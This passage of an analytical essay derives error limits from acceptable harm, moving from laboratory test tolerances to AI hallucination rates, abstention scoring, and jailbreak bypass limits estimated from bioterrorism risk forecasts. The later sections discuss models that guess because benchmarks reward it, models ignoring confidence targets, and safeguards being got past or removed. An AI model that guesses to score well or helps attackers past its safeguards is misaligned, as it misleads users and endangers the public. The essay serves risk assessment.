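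Many of the wrong doses were off by only one step in the table, and the simulation did not show that the wrong doses hurt anyone. Larger errors affected more than 5% of doses only when bias or imprecision exceeded about 10%. The simulation therefore supports a limit on bias and imprecision of 1–2% if the aim is to avoid any wrong dose, or about 10% if the aim is to avoid only large errors.

Laboratory medicine has graded errors by severity since at least the 1980s, when researchers introduced the error grid. This chart plots a glucose meter's readings against laboratory results and has five zones, from A (accurate enough for treatment) to E (dangerously wrong). A small group of experts drew the original zones, and more people were consulted for later versions. In 2010, Brad Karon, Boyd and George Klee used a similar idea in a simulation for patients whose blood sugar hospital staff were keeping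 within a narrow range. They started from nearly 30,000 glucose values, according to Westgard in *Getting a better grip on Glucose Meter Quality*. They concluded that an allowable error of 15% made large dosing errors unlikely, and that tightening it to 10% should also make moderate errors less common.

*Clinical Impact of Blood Glucose Monitoring Accuracy* (Campos-Náñez, Fortwaengler and Breton, 2017) simulated how 43 commercial meters would affect the health of virtual patients with type 1 diabetes over 30 days. Random events were the same in every run, so any difference in health came from the meter. Meters that read too high led to lower HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, presumably because they prompted larger insulin doses. Bias also changed the number of episodes of severe hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar. A meter can therefore do well on one outcome and badly on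 the other, so someone has to decide how many episodes of severe hypoglycaemia are acceptable for a lower average blood sugar.

### The acceptable misclassification rate

A simulation shows how many patients a given error would misclassify, but setting a limit also requires deciding how many misclassified patients are acceptable. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary test. Healthy people average 30 on the test, with a standard deviation of 5, and people with the disease average 60, with a standard deviation of 10. If the test must detect at least 90% of people with the disease and give a negative result to at least 80% of healthy people, its imprecision can be up to 20% when there is no bias.

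A decision threshold of about 40 reproduces these figures, so the same simulation can be rerun with stricter requirements. If the test has to detect 95% of the sick instead of 90%, the tolerable imprecision falls from 20% to about 13%. At 97% it is about 7%. At 98% no analyser is good enough, because more than 2% of sick people have true values below 40 and even a perfect measurement would miss them. The tolerable imprecision therefore depends on the required detection rate, which was set outside the simulation.

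One way to get such a number is to ask doctors. Emergency departments see many patients with chest pain, and most are not having a heart attack. Doctors measure troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, to help decide who can go home. *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event* (Than, Herbert and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey of 1,029 emergency clinicians from the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They were asked what risk they would accept that a patient they sent home would have a major adverse cardiac event within 30 days. The term usually covers death, a heart attack or a procedure to reopen a blocked artery. Forty per cent accepted a risk of 1% or more, and 55% accepted 0.5% or more. The researchers concluded that clinicians may expect a testing strategy to have a sensitivity of at least 99%.

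That conclusion may be stricter than the answers require, because the risk among patients sent home differs from the share of cardiac events missed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will have a cardiac event, and the test clears 540 of the other 900. With a sensitivity of 95%, the test misses five events, so the risk among the 545 patients sent home is five in 545, or 0.9%. A doctor who accepts a 1% risk should be satisfied with this test. A sensitivity of 99% would lower the risk to about 0.2%.

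Surveys also disagree about the acceptable miss rate, with answers differing by a factor of up to 500. In 2018 the American College of Emergency Physicians recommended accepting a rate of 1–2%. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, polled 126 participants at an online conference in 2021 and found that only 31% were comfortable with that rate. Half would accept no more than 0.01% to 0.1%. MDedge's *Discharge Error Rate for Chest Pain* describes an earlier survey of experienced emergency physicians at two Boston hospitals, whose answers ranged from 1% to 5%, with a narrow majority choosing 1–2%.

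Only a small, self-selected group of the more than 2,000 people at the conference answered the poll, so its percentages may not represent the profession. The paper reporting it suggests that fear of lawsuits makes doctors cautious, and that the word "missed" may have made the question sound like one about negligence. It also points out that caution can harm patients, because those who stay in hospital unnecessarily risk infections, falls and procedures they do not need. A survey about missed events alone does not measure those harms.

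### Product profiles and net benefit

A target product profile states, before a test exists, how well it must perform to meet a medical need. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the MHRA published one for rapid tests that staff could use at the bedside or in a clinic. An acceptable test needed a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 95%. The desirable levels were at least 95% for sensitivity and 99% for specificity. Manufacturers, health professionals and regulators had agreed on what they considered the minimum.

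A profile gives manufacturers a fixed target, and its two levels let an adequate test go on sale while a better one is in development. But the numbers come from expert opinion. Requirements for medical tests tend to cluster at 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%, and the harms and benefits for so many different diseases are unlikely to balance at round numbers.

Sally Lord and colleagues proposed a more systematic procedure in 2019. It has five steps and asks what a test must achieve for patients to do better than they do under current practice. The measure is net benefit:

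net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / number of people tested

Here w is the harm of one false positive divided by the benefit of one true positive. If missing a sick person is nine times as bad as a false alarm, w is 1/9.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people are sick. Test A finds 95 of them and gives 180 false alarms, while Test B finds 85 and gives 45. If missing a sick person is 9 times as bad as a false alarm (w = 1/9), Test A has a net benefit of 75 per 1,000 people (95 − 20) and Test B has 80 (85 − 5), so Test B is better. If missing a sick person is 19 times as bad, Test A is better, by about 86 to 83.

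The formula can also produce a minimum requirement. Suppose current practice achieves 70 per 1,000 with w at 1/9. A new test that raises 90 false alarms loses 10 points for them, so it must find at least 80 of the 100 sick people to match current practice. The laboratory can then simulate how much bias and imprecision would push the sensitivity below 80%.

Somebody still has to choose w, and hospitals with different budgets or patients may choose differently. The procedure improves on a survey by forcing people to consider false alarms as well as missed cases. The question of how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case is also easier to discuss than whether sensitivity should be 90% or 95%.

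### Why limits for the same test disagree

For HbA1c, the long-term blood-sugar test, the limits can vary widely. In a 2021 review, Tze Ping Loh and colleagues collected 18 papers on how good the test has to be. Eight used Model 1b, and three of those gave no numerical limit. The other five set limits on imprecision ranging from 2% to 9%.

Most of the simulations and statistical studies set the limit for imprecision at 2% to 5%. The 9% limit came from a survey in six countries that asked general practitioners how much a patient's HbA1c would have to change before they altered the treatment. The researchers then calculated how imprecise the test could be and still detect such a change with 95% certainty. Requiring only 80% certainty would have raised the limit to 25%. The doctors also tolerated less error when HbA1c was rising, and the patient getting worse, than when it was falling.

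A simpler case makes the calculation easier to follow. Beta-hydroxybutyrate is an acid that builds up in the blood during diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Doctors treating a patient with a level of 3.0 mmol/L want to know whether it has fallen by 0.5, or 16.7%. Both results contain random error, so the difference between them scatters by √2 times the CV. To be 95% sure that a fall of this size is real, the test must satisfy

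1.645 × √2 × CV ≤ 16.7%

which gives a CV of about 7%. Replacing 1.645 with the values for 99% and 90% certainty gives about 5% and 9%. Eric Kilpatrick and colleagues published these limits in 2023. For sorting patients into four diagnostic categories, they found that the same test could have a CV of up to 21.5%, even at more than 99% certainty.

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from asking different questions, and both limits can be right. A laboratory that uses one method for several purposes has to meet the strictest limit or tell doctors which uses the method is unsuitable for. In 2023, Emmi Rotgers and colleagues calculated limits for HbA1c of 4.3% for diagnosis and 2.4% for monitoring, and recommended the stricter limit for general use. Those figures apply to results in mmol/mol. For results in the older percentage unit, the limits are 2.6% and 1.6%, because the two scales have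 different zero points. Some papers may therefore appear to disagree only because they use different units.

### Different patients, new treatments

A limit that suits one population may be wrong for another. An upward bias of 3 mmol/mol in an HbA1c analyser causes false diagnoses of diabetes only in people with true values between 45 and 48. If 1% of the people tested in a young town were in that range, and 5% in an older town, the bias would misclassify five times the proportion of people tested in the older town. Studies have also found that tests tend to have higher sensitivity and lower specificity where a disease is more common, because the mix of mild and severe cases is different.

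Researchers established the decision threshold using particular analysers, which had errors of their own. If those analysers read slightly high, the threshold is slightly high too, and a laboratory that removes all bias from its own method will diagnose fewer people than the researchers intended. For this purpose, a method's agreement with the original analysers matters more than its agreement with the true value, although some of those analysers no longer exist.

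Misclassification also harms some patients more than others. Missing diabetes in someone with an HbA1c of 49 mmol/mol, just above the threshold of 48, matters less than missing it in someone with 55, who is more likely to benefit from treatment. A simulation that counts these errors equally overstates the importance of borderline cases, which are the most common kind. Doctors also rarely act on a borderline result alone. They repeat the test or look at the patient's other results and symptoms. Most simulations leave this out, so they probably exaggerate the harm.

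New treatments can make an old limit obsolete. LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries, is the main target of cholesterol-lowering drugs. An American expert programme set limits of 4% for bias and for imprecision when the main decision thresholds were 2.6 and 4.9 mmol/L. European guidelines now aim for less than 1.8 mmol/L in patients at high risk of heart disease and less than 1.4 in those at very high risk. Cole and colleagues simulated the old limits with risk groups that extended down to 1.8 mmol/L, and found that up to 10% of patients could end up in the wrong group. They proposed lowering both limits to 3%, which most current methods can achieve. The improvement was modest and came mostly from the lower bias. No study has shown that it would make patients healthier.

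### Recent work and the charge of arbitrariness

Laboratory specialists are still trying to turn Model 1b into a routine procedure. Panteghini reports that, according to expert groups, any such limit depends on the acceptable misclassification rate, the patients and clinical setting, and the intended use of the test. He shows how to apply the model using troponin, a sensible example because doctors rely on it heavily and guidelines give definite thresholds. For troponin, the intended use matters because the main danger is a missed heart attack when a low result is the reason for sending a patient home, but unnecessary treatment when a high result leads to a diagnosis.

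A 2025 workshop in Prague dealt only with Model 1b. Horvath and colleagues write in their report that specialists are still debating which methods are best and which model suits which measurand. There is no standard method for deriving a Model 1b limit, and no agreed way to judge the quality of a study that proposes one.

Critics object that the whole procedure is arbitrary, because even a precise simulation depends on an acceptable misclassification rate that comes from a survey, a committee or a conventional round number. The chest-pain surveys support this criticism, since a laboratory could justify very different limits by choosing which doctors' answers to use. The procedure can also be circular, because experts' views about tolerable error depend on the tests they are used to. A limit meant to reflect patients' needs may therefore partly describe current technology.

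This approach can be defended because it states its judgements, which lets others examine them. Anyone who thinks that 5% is too many wrong insulin doses can put 2% into the same simulation and see what limit results. Patients can object that a survey consulted only doctors. A bare figure such as "imprecision below 4%" contains the same kind of judgement, but nobody can tell what it was. Wytze Oosterhuis, a clinical chemist, has argued that all models rest on assumptions and that the task is to agree on a useful one with as few flaws as possible.

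This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, provided that the people who set a limit publish the rate they chose and their reasons. It answers the charge of circularity less well, because experts who are open about their views may still have formed them by using today's tests. Records of what doctors do may help a little. Hyohdoh and colleagues (2021) analysed 65 million test results from 99,000 patients to find the values at which doctors ordered a repeat test or started a drug. Such records show which errors would change a patient's treatment, which an opinion survey cannot show, but those doctors were also relying on the tests they had.

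## Outcome-based limits for hallucination

The glucose-meter simulations counted the wrong insulin doses that resulted from wrong readings. The same method suits hallucination, because a false statement usually causes harm only if a person fails to catch it. Suppose an AI tool summarises a hospital letter and adds a penicillin allergy that the patient does not have. The doctor may spot the mistake and delete it. If it stays in the record, the patient may never need an antibiotic, or may recover just as well on a different one.

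### From acceptable harm to a hallucination limit

Four numbers describe this chain of events:

- h, the share of answers that contain a false statement;
- u, the share of those errors that the user does not notice;
- a, the share of unnoticed errors that the user acts on;
- d, the share of those actions that cause harm.

Multiplying them gives the harm rate per answer:

harm rate = h × u × a × d

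If a hospital decides that the harm rate must not exceed H, the limit on the hallucination rate is

h ≤ H / (u × a × d)

Suppose the hospital accepts one harmed patient per 100,000 summaries. Its doctors miss 40% of false statements and act on 10% of those they miss, and 5% of those actions harm the patient. Then u × a × d is 0.002, and the limit is 0.00001 / 0.002, or 0.5%. If the tool displayed the original letter beside each sentence and doctors then missed only 20% of false statements, the limit would double to 1%. The limit therefore depends on the users and the screen layout as well as the harm the hospital will accept.

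Averages can understate harm when the more dangerous errors are also harder to notice. In a hypothetical tool, half the errors are wrong doses and half are garbled sentences. Doctors miss 90% of the wrong doses, and half of those missed cause harm. They miss 10% of the garbled sentences, and 1% of those missed cause harm. About 23% of all errors therefore cause harm, but multiplying the average miss rate (50%) by the average of the two harm rates (25.5%) gives only 13%. It is safer to calculate the harm rate for each type of error separately and then combine them.

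### How often people catch the errors

The share of errors that users miss is the best-studied link after the hallucination rate itself, and the estimates vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These radiologists could see the mammograms, whereas a doctor reading a summary without opening the original letter would have less chance of noticing a mistake.

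People also miss invented text. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts assessed a model's answers to scholarly questions. The model often invented citation details, but the experts rarely noticed without prompting, and one noticed only because the model had got the expert's own name wrong. When the researchers gave them a structured list of error types, hallucinations were among the errors they found most often.

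*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 health professionals at a Romanian hospital, of whom 56 used AI for clinical documents at least weekly. On average, those users said they checked 70% of the drafts line by line. If these checks caught 80% of errors, and all errors in the other 30% of drafts got through, users would miss 44% of errors (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2). Nearly two-thirds of the users had seen at least one error that could have affected a patient.

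Review works much better when correcting the text is the main task. *For the record*, a review of AI dictation in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, so about an eighth remained. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

These studies put the share of missed errors between an eighth and about 80%. All else being equal, the strictest limit based on these figures would be about six times as tight as the loosest. A hospital can narrow the range by planting known errors in a sample of drafts and counting how many its staff find. Asking staff how many errors they miss will not work. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 14% of participants were unsure whether they had ever come across a hallucination.

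### From a missed error to a harmed patient

Much less is known about what happens after someone misses an error. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the replies an AI tool drafted to patients' messages. That could be a rough starting value for *a* in a similar service, though a clinician may remove the error before using a draft.

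Studies of harm mostly measure the harm an error could cause. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a tool that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. They reviewed 356 of the 7,545 notes and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it might cause if nobody corrected it. The Romanian survey defined a clinically relevant error in much the same way. Such ratings help estimate d, but treating them as actual harm ignores the steps at which the doctor might notice the error or never act on it.

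*Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025) suggests having experts judge whether an error would change how a doctor manages the patient. Laboratories do something similar when they count changed treatments instead of following patients for years. Expert judgement is probably the most practical measure for now.

Calculating a harm rate per patient requires the hallucination rate per note. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* cites a rate of about 1.5% per sentence, from nearly 13,000 sentences of clinical notes. If errors fell at random, roughly 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination.

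The chain is shorter for a lawyer's brief. Opposing lawyers look up the precedents, so an invented case that the filing lawyer misses will probably be exposed in court and harm the client or the lawyer. Because a and d are both close to 1, the risk of harm depends almost entirely on the hallucination rate and on whether the filing lawyer checks the citations.

### When an answer is worth the risk

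A model that can abstain does not have to risk an error on every question. Let a right answer gain 1 point, a wrong answer cost c points and an abstention score 0. If the chance of error is e, the expected value of answering is

(1 − e) − c × e = 1 − (1 + c) × e

This is above zero only when

e < 1 / (1 + c)

If the harm from a wrong answer is 9 times the benefit of a right one, the model should answer only when the chance of error is below 10%. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the cut-off is 1%.

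The harm chain determines c, the expected harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. Suppose a wrong dose that reaches a patient does 1,000 times as much harm as a right answer does good, and 1% of wrong answers reach a patient. Then c is about 10 and the cut-off is about 9%. If checking became careless and 10% reached a patient, c would be about 100 and the cut-off about 1%.

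Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed building the same rule into the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark each answer simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under such marking a guess can only help, so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess. Their alternative states a confidence target, t, in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, and the scoring is

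- right answer: 1 point;
- "I don't know": 0 points;
- wrong answer: minus t / (1 − t) points.

The penalty equals c, so a target of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, 75% to 3 and 90% to 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an equivalent scheme in which a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. If t is 0.75, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

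Neither paper derives its targets from harm. The 2025 paper says that the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm but calls this impractical, because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. It argues that even arbitrary targets make a fair test as long as the question includes them. Arbitrary targets are reasonable for ranking models, but a hospital cannot set t arbitrarily if it wants to protect its patients. It has to estimate c from its own harm chain, however roughly, and can then use the scoring rule to test whether a model behaves accordingly.

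### A limit on each answer and a limit on the average

The harm chain limits the average hallucination rate, while the 1/(1 + c) rule applies to each answer separately. A model can keep its average rate within 1/(1 + c) and still give many answers that it should have withheld.

Suppose c is 9, so the cut-off is 10%, and a model faces 100 questions. Its chance of error is 1% on 80 of them, 8% on ten and 40% on the last ten. If it answers everything, it makes 5.6 errors on average, a rate of 5.6%, which is below the cut-off, and scores 94.4 − 9 × 5.6, or 44. If it abstains on the ten hardest questions, it makes 1.6 errors in 90 answers, a rate of 1.8%, and scores 74.

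An average limit can also be too strict. A limit of 1% would make the model also abstain on the ten questions with an 8% chance of error, and its score would fall to 72. For this set of questions, a sensible average limit is about 1.8%, the rate that results from applying the 10% cut-off correctly. A different mix of questions would give a different average limit, even with the same c.

A model can apply the cut-off only if it estimates its own chance of error well and acts on that estimate. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from late 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more often as the stated target rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

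Smaller models can do worse. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. With a target of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% should have increased the rate, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point. The target had little effect even when Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right. A buyer who saw only the 91% abstention rate might have thought these models were cautious.

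Ordinary software can apply the cut-off instead. It calibrates the model's confidence using questions with known answers, then blocks any answer whose calibrated confidence is below the cut-off. Moon found that this filter did not transfer well. After calibration on one set of trivia questions, it did worse than the simple "I abstain" line on another set at a 75% target. A hospital would need to calibrate the filter on its own questions.

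### A worked case from Finnish health records

In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 people who had undergone breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. For example, the models had to say whether a patient had received drug treatment before surgery. An automatic grader compared the answers of the best model, Llama-3.1-70B, with an oncologist's and flagged 78 as wrong. An oncologist reviewed these and found that 15 were correct, 15 had clinically insignificant errors and 48, or 2.9% of all 1,664 answers, had clinically significant errors.

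That figure could be too low. Nobody reviewed the 1,586 answers that the grader passed, and if it missed significant errors in 1% of them, the total would rise from 48 to 64. The researchers also dropped every question that the oncologist answered differently when labelling the records a second time, about one in eight. Those were probably the harder questions, and doctors in a clinic would still ask them. The figure could also be too high, because some of the 48 errors may have been answers of "unknown" when the record contained the information, which would make them needless abstentions rather than hallucinations.

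The decision rule gives a rough first check. With 48 significant errors and 1,616 other answers, using the model for every question is better than not using it if the harm from a significant error is less than about 34 times the benefit of a good answer. This assumes that not using the model does no harm.

To set a limit, the hospital would also need to know how often its doctors miss such errors, how often they act on them and how often that harms a patient. The study was retrospective and measured none of these. With invented figures, suppose doctors act on 20% of the errors they miss, 10% of those actions do harm, and the hospital accepts one harmed patient per 10,000 questions. The limit then depends on how many errors the doctors miss:

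| Share of errors missed | Limit on significant errors | Model at 2.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | Fails |
| 20% | 2.5% | Fails |
| 10% | 5% | Passes |

The same model's test result is acceptable in a careful clinic but not in a hurried one. The hospital also needs to know how often its doctors overlook or misread something when they search the records themselves, because a tool that harms one patient per 10,000 questions may still be an improvement.

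Asking each question in two wordings is a simple way to expose some of the errors. Saukkoriipi and colleagues did this, and in 16 cases one wording produced a correct answer and the other a clinically significant error. A tool that asked both and warned the doctor when the answers disagreed would catch errors of this kind, but it would miss those that the model repeats in both wordings.

### What error rates people say they accept

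Somebody has to set the acceptable harm rate, H, by judgement. Several surveys have collected opinions on AI errors, but most of the questions concerned systems that read medical images, so the answers are only an indirect guide to hallucination.

*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports a February 2022 survey of radiology staff at a Danish hospital, who were asked what error rates they would accept in reports on knee arthritis. The average answers from 44 people were 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI. Under the 1/(1 + c) rule, these limits imply that the harm from a wrong report is about 8 times the benefit of a right one if a person wrote it, and about 14 times if an AI model did. The same error harms the patient equally in both cases, so a limit based purely on that harm should be the same for both. The sample was also small and included secretaries,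 and the answers varied widely.

Women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish study, were far more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from an AI. Most of them expected technology not to make mistakes, but two gave a better argument for being stricter with machines. They pointed out that an AI's errors are systematic, whereas one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage. A hospital could allow for this by setting a limit on total harm across all its patients as well as on harm per answer.

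Some of the aversion to AI errors may come from the way researchers ask about them. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients ranked hypothetical services that differed in several ways at once. They cared most about the error rate and whether there was a second checker, and little about whether a human or an AI made the decision or did the checking. Questions that force a trade-off are probably a better basis for a limit than a request for a single percentage.

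In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% of the Australian dermatologists surveyed said that an AI's error rate must match that of the best-performing dermatologist. This standard is based on achievable performance and doesn't show how much harm would be acceptable. These surveys would be more useful for setting outcome-based limits if they asked how many harmed patients people would accept for a given benefit. The model's acceptable error rate could then be calculated from the chain linking errors to harm.

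### When users check less

In the formula for the limit, the share of errors that users miss is fixed, but people may check less as a model improves. Suppose users miss 30% of errors when 5% of answers are wrong, and 90% when only 1% are wrong. Unnoticed errors then fall from 1.5% of answers to 0.9%, so the harm falls by only 40% even though the error rate falls by 80%.

There is some evidence of this effect. In the Romanian survey, users with more trust in AI checked a smaller share of their drafts, although the correlation was modest and a single survey cannot show which came first. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* simulated nurses and other clinicians working with AI advice of varying accuracy. As accuracy rose from 50% to 90%, average reliance on the advice rose by about 8 percentage points. Better advice more than made up for weaker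 checking, and total errors fell from 41% to 9% for novices on complex tasks. The simulation stopped at 90% accuracy, so it cannot show what happens when a model is right 99% of the time and a user may go weeks without seeing a mistake.

A cautious hospital can set u at 1, which assumes that nobody notices any errors. In the Finnish example this gives a limit of 0.5%, which remains safe however much checking declines. However, it may exclude a tool that would have been safe with attentive users.

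Warnings alone are unlikely to solve the problem. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were warned reported noticing errors in an AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who were not, but noticing that a system makes some errors is much easier than catching each one.

### What abstaining costs

The 1/(1 + c) rule assumes that an abstention costs nothing. Often the user has to search for the answer, wait for a colleague or go without. If abstaining costs b points, the model should answer when

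e < (1 + b) / (1 + c)

When c is 9 and b is 1, the cut-off rises from 10% to 20%. If having no answer is as bad as having a wrong one, b equals c and the model should always answer. This may be nearly true for a doctor at a night clinic with no specialist to call, but not for one who has a medical library and time to use it.

Answers also take time to check. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than they would need to write their own, based on a study by Dartmouth researchers of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. A right answer from such a tool brings little benefit, so c is high even if few errors reach a patient.

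### One model, many uses

The most serious objection to an outcome-based limit is that a general model has no single c. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. Error rates also differ between uses, even within the treatment of one disease. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on real cases of cancer of the upper throat. GPT-5.1 scored 94.7 out of 100 for the quality of its decisions in diagnosis, but 54.2 in staging (working out how far the cancer has spread). An average over both tasks would hide the weakness in staging, which matters most to a doctor planning treatment.

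One solution is to set a separate limit for each use, as laboratories do when they allow different amounts of error for diagnosing and monitoring diabetes. This works well for a specialised product. A hospital that buys a tool for summarising letters knows who will read the summaries and how they will use them, and it can measure how many deliberately planted errors those readers catch. It can then set one limit for errors in allergies and doses, and a looser one for errors in details that rarely affect treatment.

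One model could in principle meet several such limits. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that training with a fixed penalty for errors gives a model only one balance between answering and abstaining. Its method instead trains models to follow whatever confidence target the user states, and the paper reports that they largely keep their general abilities. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that a penalty encourages a model to abstain but does not ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

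Setting a separate limit for each use works less well for a public chatbot, because people seldom mention what is at stake. A novelist and the parent of a sick child may ask for the dose of a painkiller in the same words. The developer can apply the parent's stricter limit to both, but then the novelist will sometimes get no answer to a harmless question. That seems acceptable for drug doses. If the developer did the same for every subject where someone might come to harm, the chatbot would abstain so often that many people would switch to a less careful one.

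## Outcome-based limits for jailbreaks and dangerous requests

A hallucination can hurt someone even though everybody involved meant well. A jailbreak or a missing refusal does serious harm only if the user wants to cause it and can act on the help. Many people who ask a model about pathogens or power grids are students, novelists or bored. The chain from failure to catastrophe therefore starts with the attackers, and three numbers describe it:

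- N, the number of capable attackers who turn to the model each year;
- b, the chance that each of them gets past the safeguards (the bypass probability);
- k, the chance that the help then causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise occur.

Multiplying them gives the expected number of added catastrophes per year:

added catastrophes per year = N × b × k

If T is the highest number that someone will tolerate, the limit on the bypass probability is

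b ≤ T / (N × k)

The formula has the same form as the one for hallucination, but its inputs are much harder to measure because researchers cannot recruit bioterrorists as study participants.

### From a tolerance to a bypass limit

All the inputs in this example are invented. Suppose the tolerance is 1 in 10,000 per year, or one added catastrophe every 10,000 years on average. There are between 10 and 1,000 capable attackers a year, and the chance that help leads to a catastrophe is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The limits on the bypass probability are then:

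| Capable attackers per year | k = 1 in a million | k = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No constraint | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.01% |

In the top left cell, the risk would be only a tenth of the tolerance even if all ten attackers got through. In the bottom right cell, the safeguards have to stop 9,999 of every 10,000 attackers.

Given this spread, no one can credibly claim to have derived one precise limit from harm alone. Assuming fewer attackers gives a looser limit, so a developer or a critic could choose the number that gives the limit they want. Some limits are still more defensible than others. A bypass probability of 0.01% meets the tolerance in all four cells, while one of 20% fails in three.

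It also doesn't justify choosing a limit from the middle of the table. Someone who thinks the four cells are equally likely should average their risks, which gives a limit of 0.04%. The bottom right cell accounts for almost all of that average. If new evidence ruled out that cell and left the other three equally likely, the limit would rise to 2.7%. Finding out whether the worst case is realistic can therefore matter more than refining the other estimates.

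### Forecasts of engineered epidemics

One way to estimate the inputs is to survey experts and skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change in thirteen scenarios for AI capabilities. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments on paper. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

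The survey also asked about safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if companies kept model weights private and protected their models against jailbreaks, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These measures removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. The experts estimated their combined effect, so we can't tell how much jailbreak resistance contributed. The remaining 0.1 points would be an added risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times the invented tolerance.

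A later experiment gave forecasters a rare chance to compare their predictions with results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had AI models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the three main tasks. Only 6.6% of the internet group (about five people) and 5.2% of the AI group (about four) did. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%.

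So experts had underestimated AI's performance on a written test and overestimated its usefulness in the laboratory. The trial had too few successes to rule out a moderate benefit, and it provides little evidence about newer models. Even so, after seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates moved closer together. The middle half of their first-round estimates had ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

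In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the annual risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or very small group, drawing on past cases, interviews and comparisons with other rare events. His calculation multiplies the number of people with various levels of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would not be stopped, the share who would try in a given year and the chance that the release would start an epidemic. He put the annual risk without help from AI at 0.15%. If an AI model with no safeguards let an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make influenza virus and also helped them plan an attack competently, his estimate rose to 1.05%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 12.75%.

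Six experts and five forecasters reviewed the model and entered their own figures. Their medians were 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. The share of people who would try is one of the model's weakest inputs. Righetti assumed that 0.3 per million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try each year, with a range from 0.03 to 3.

Estimates of this kind can replace N × k in the formula, because they give the added risk if every attacker has full access to the model. Dividing the invented tolerance of 1 in 10,000 by the added risk gives a bypass limit:

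| Estimate | Added risk per year | Bypass limit |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, half of non-experts able to make influenza virus | 0.95 points | 1.1% |
| Righetti, median | 0.9 points | 1.1% |
| Righetti, median of reviewers | 0.5 points | 2% |
| Righetti, ends of his range | 0.1 to 10 points | 10% to 0.1% |

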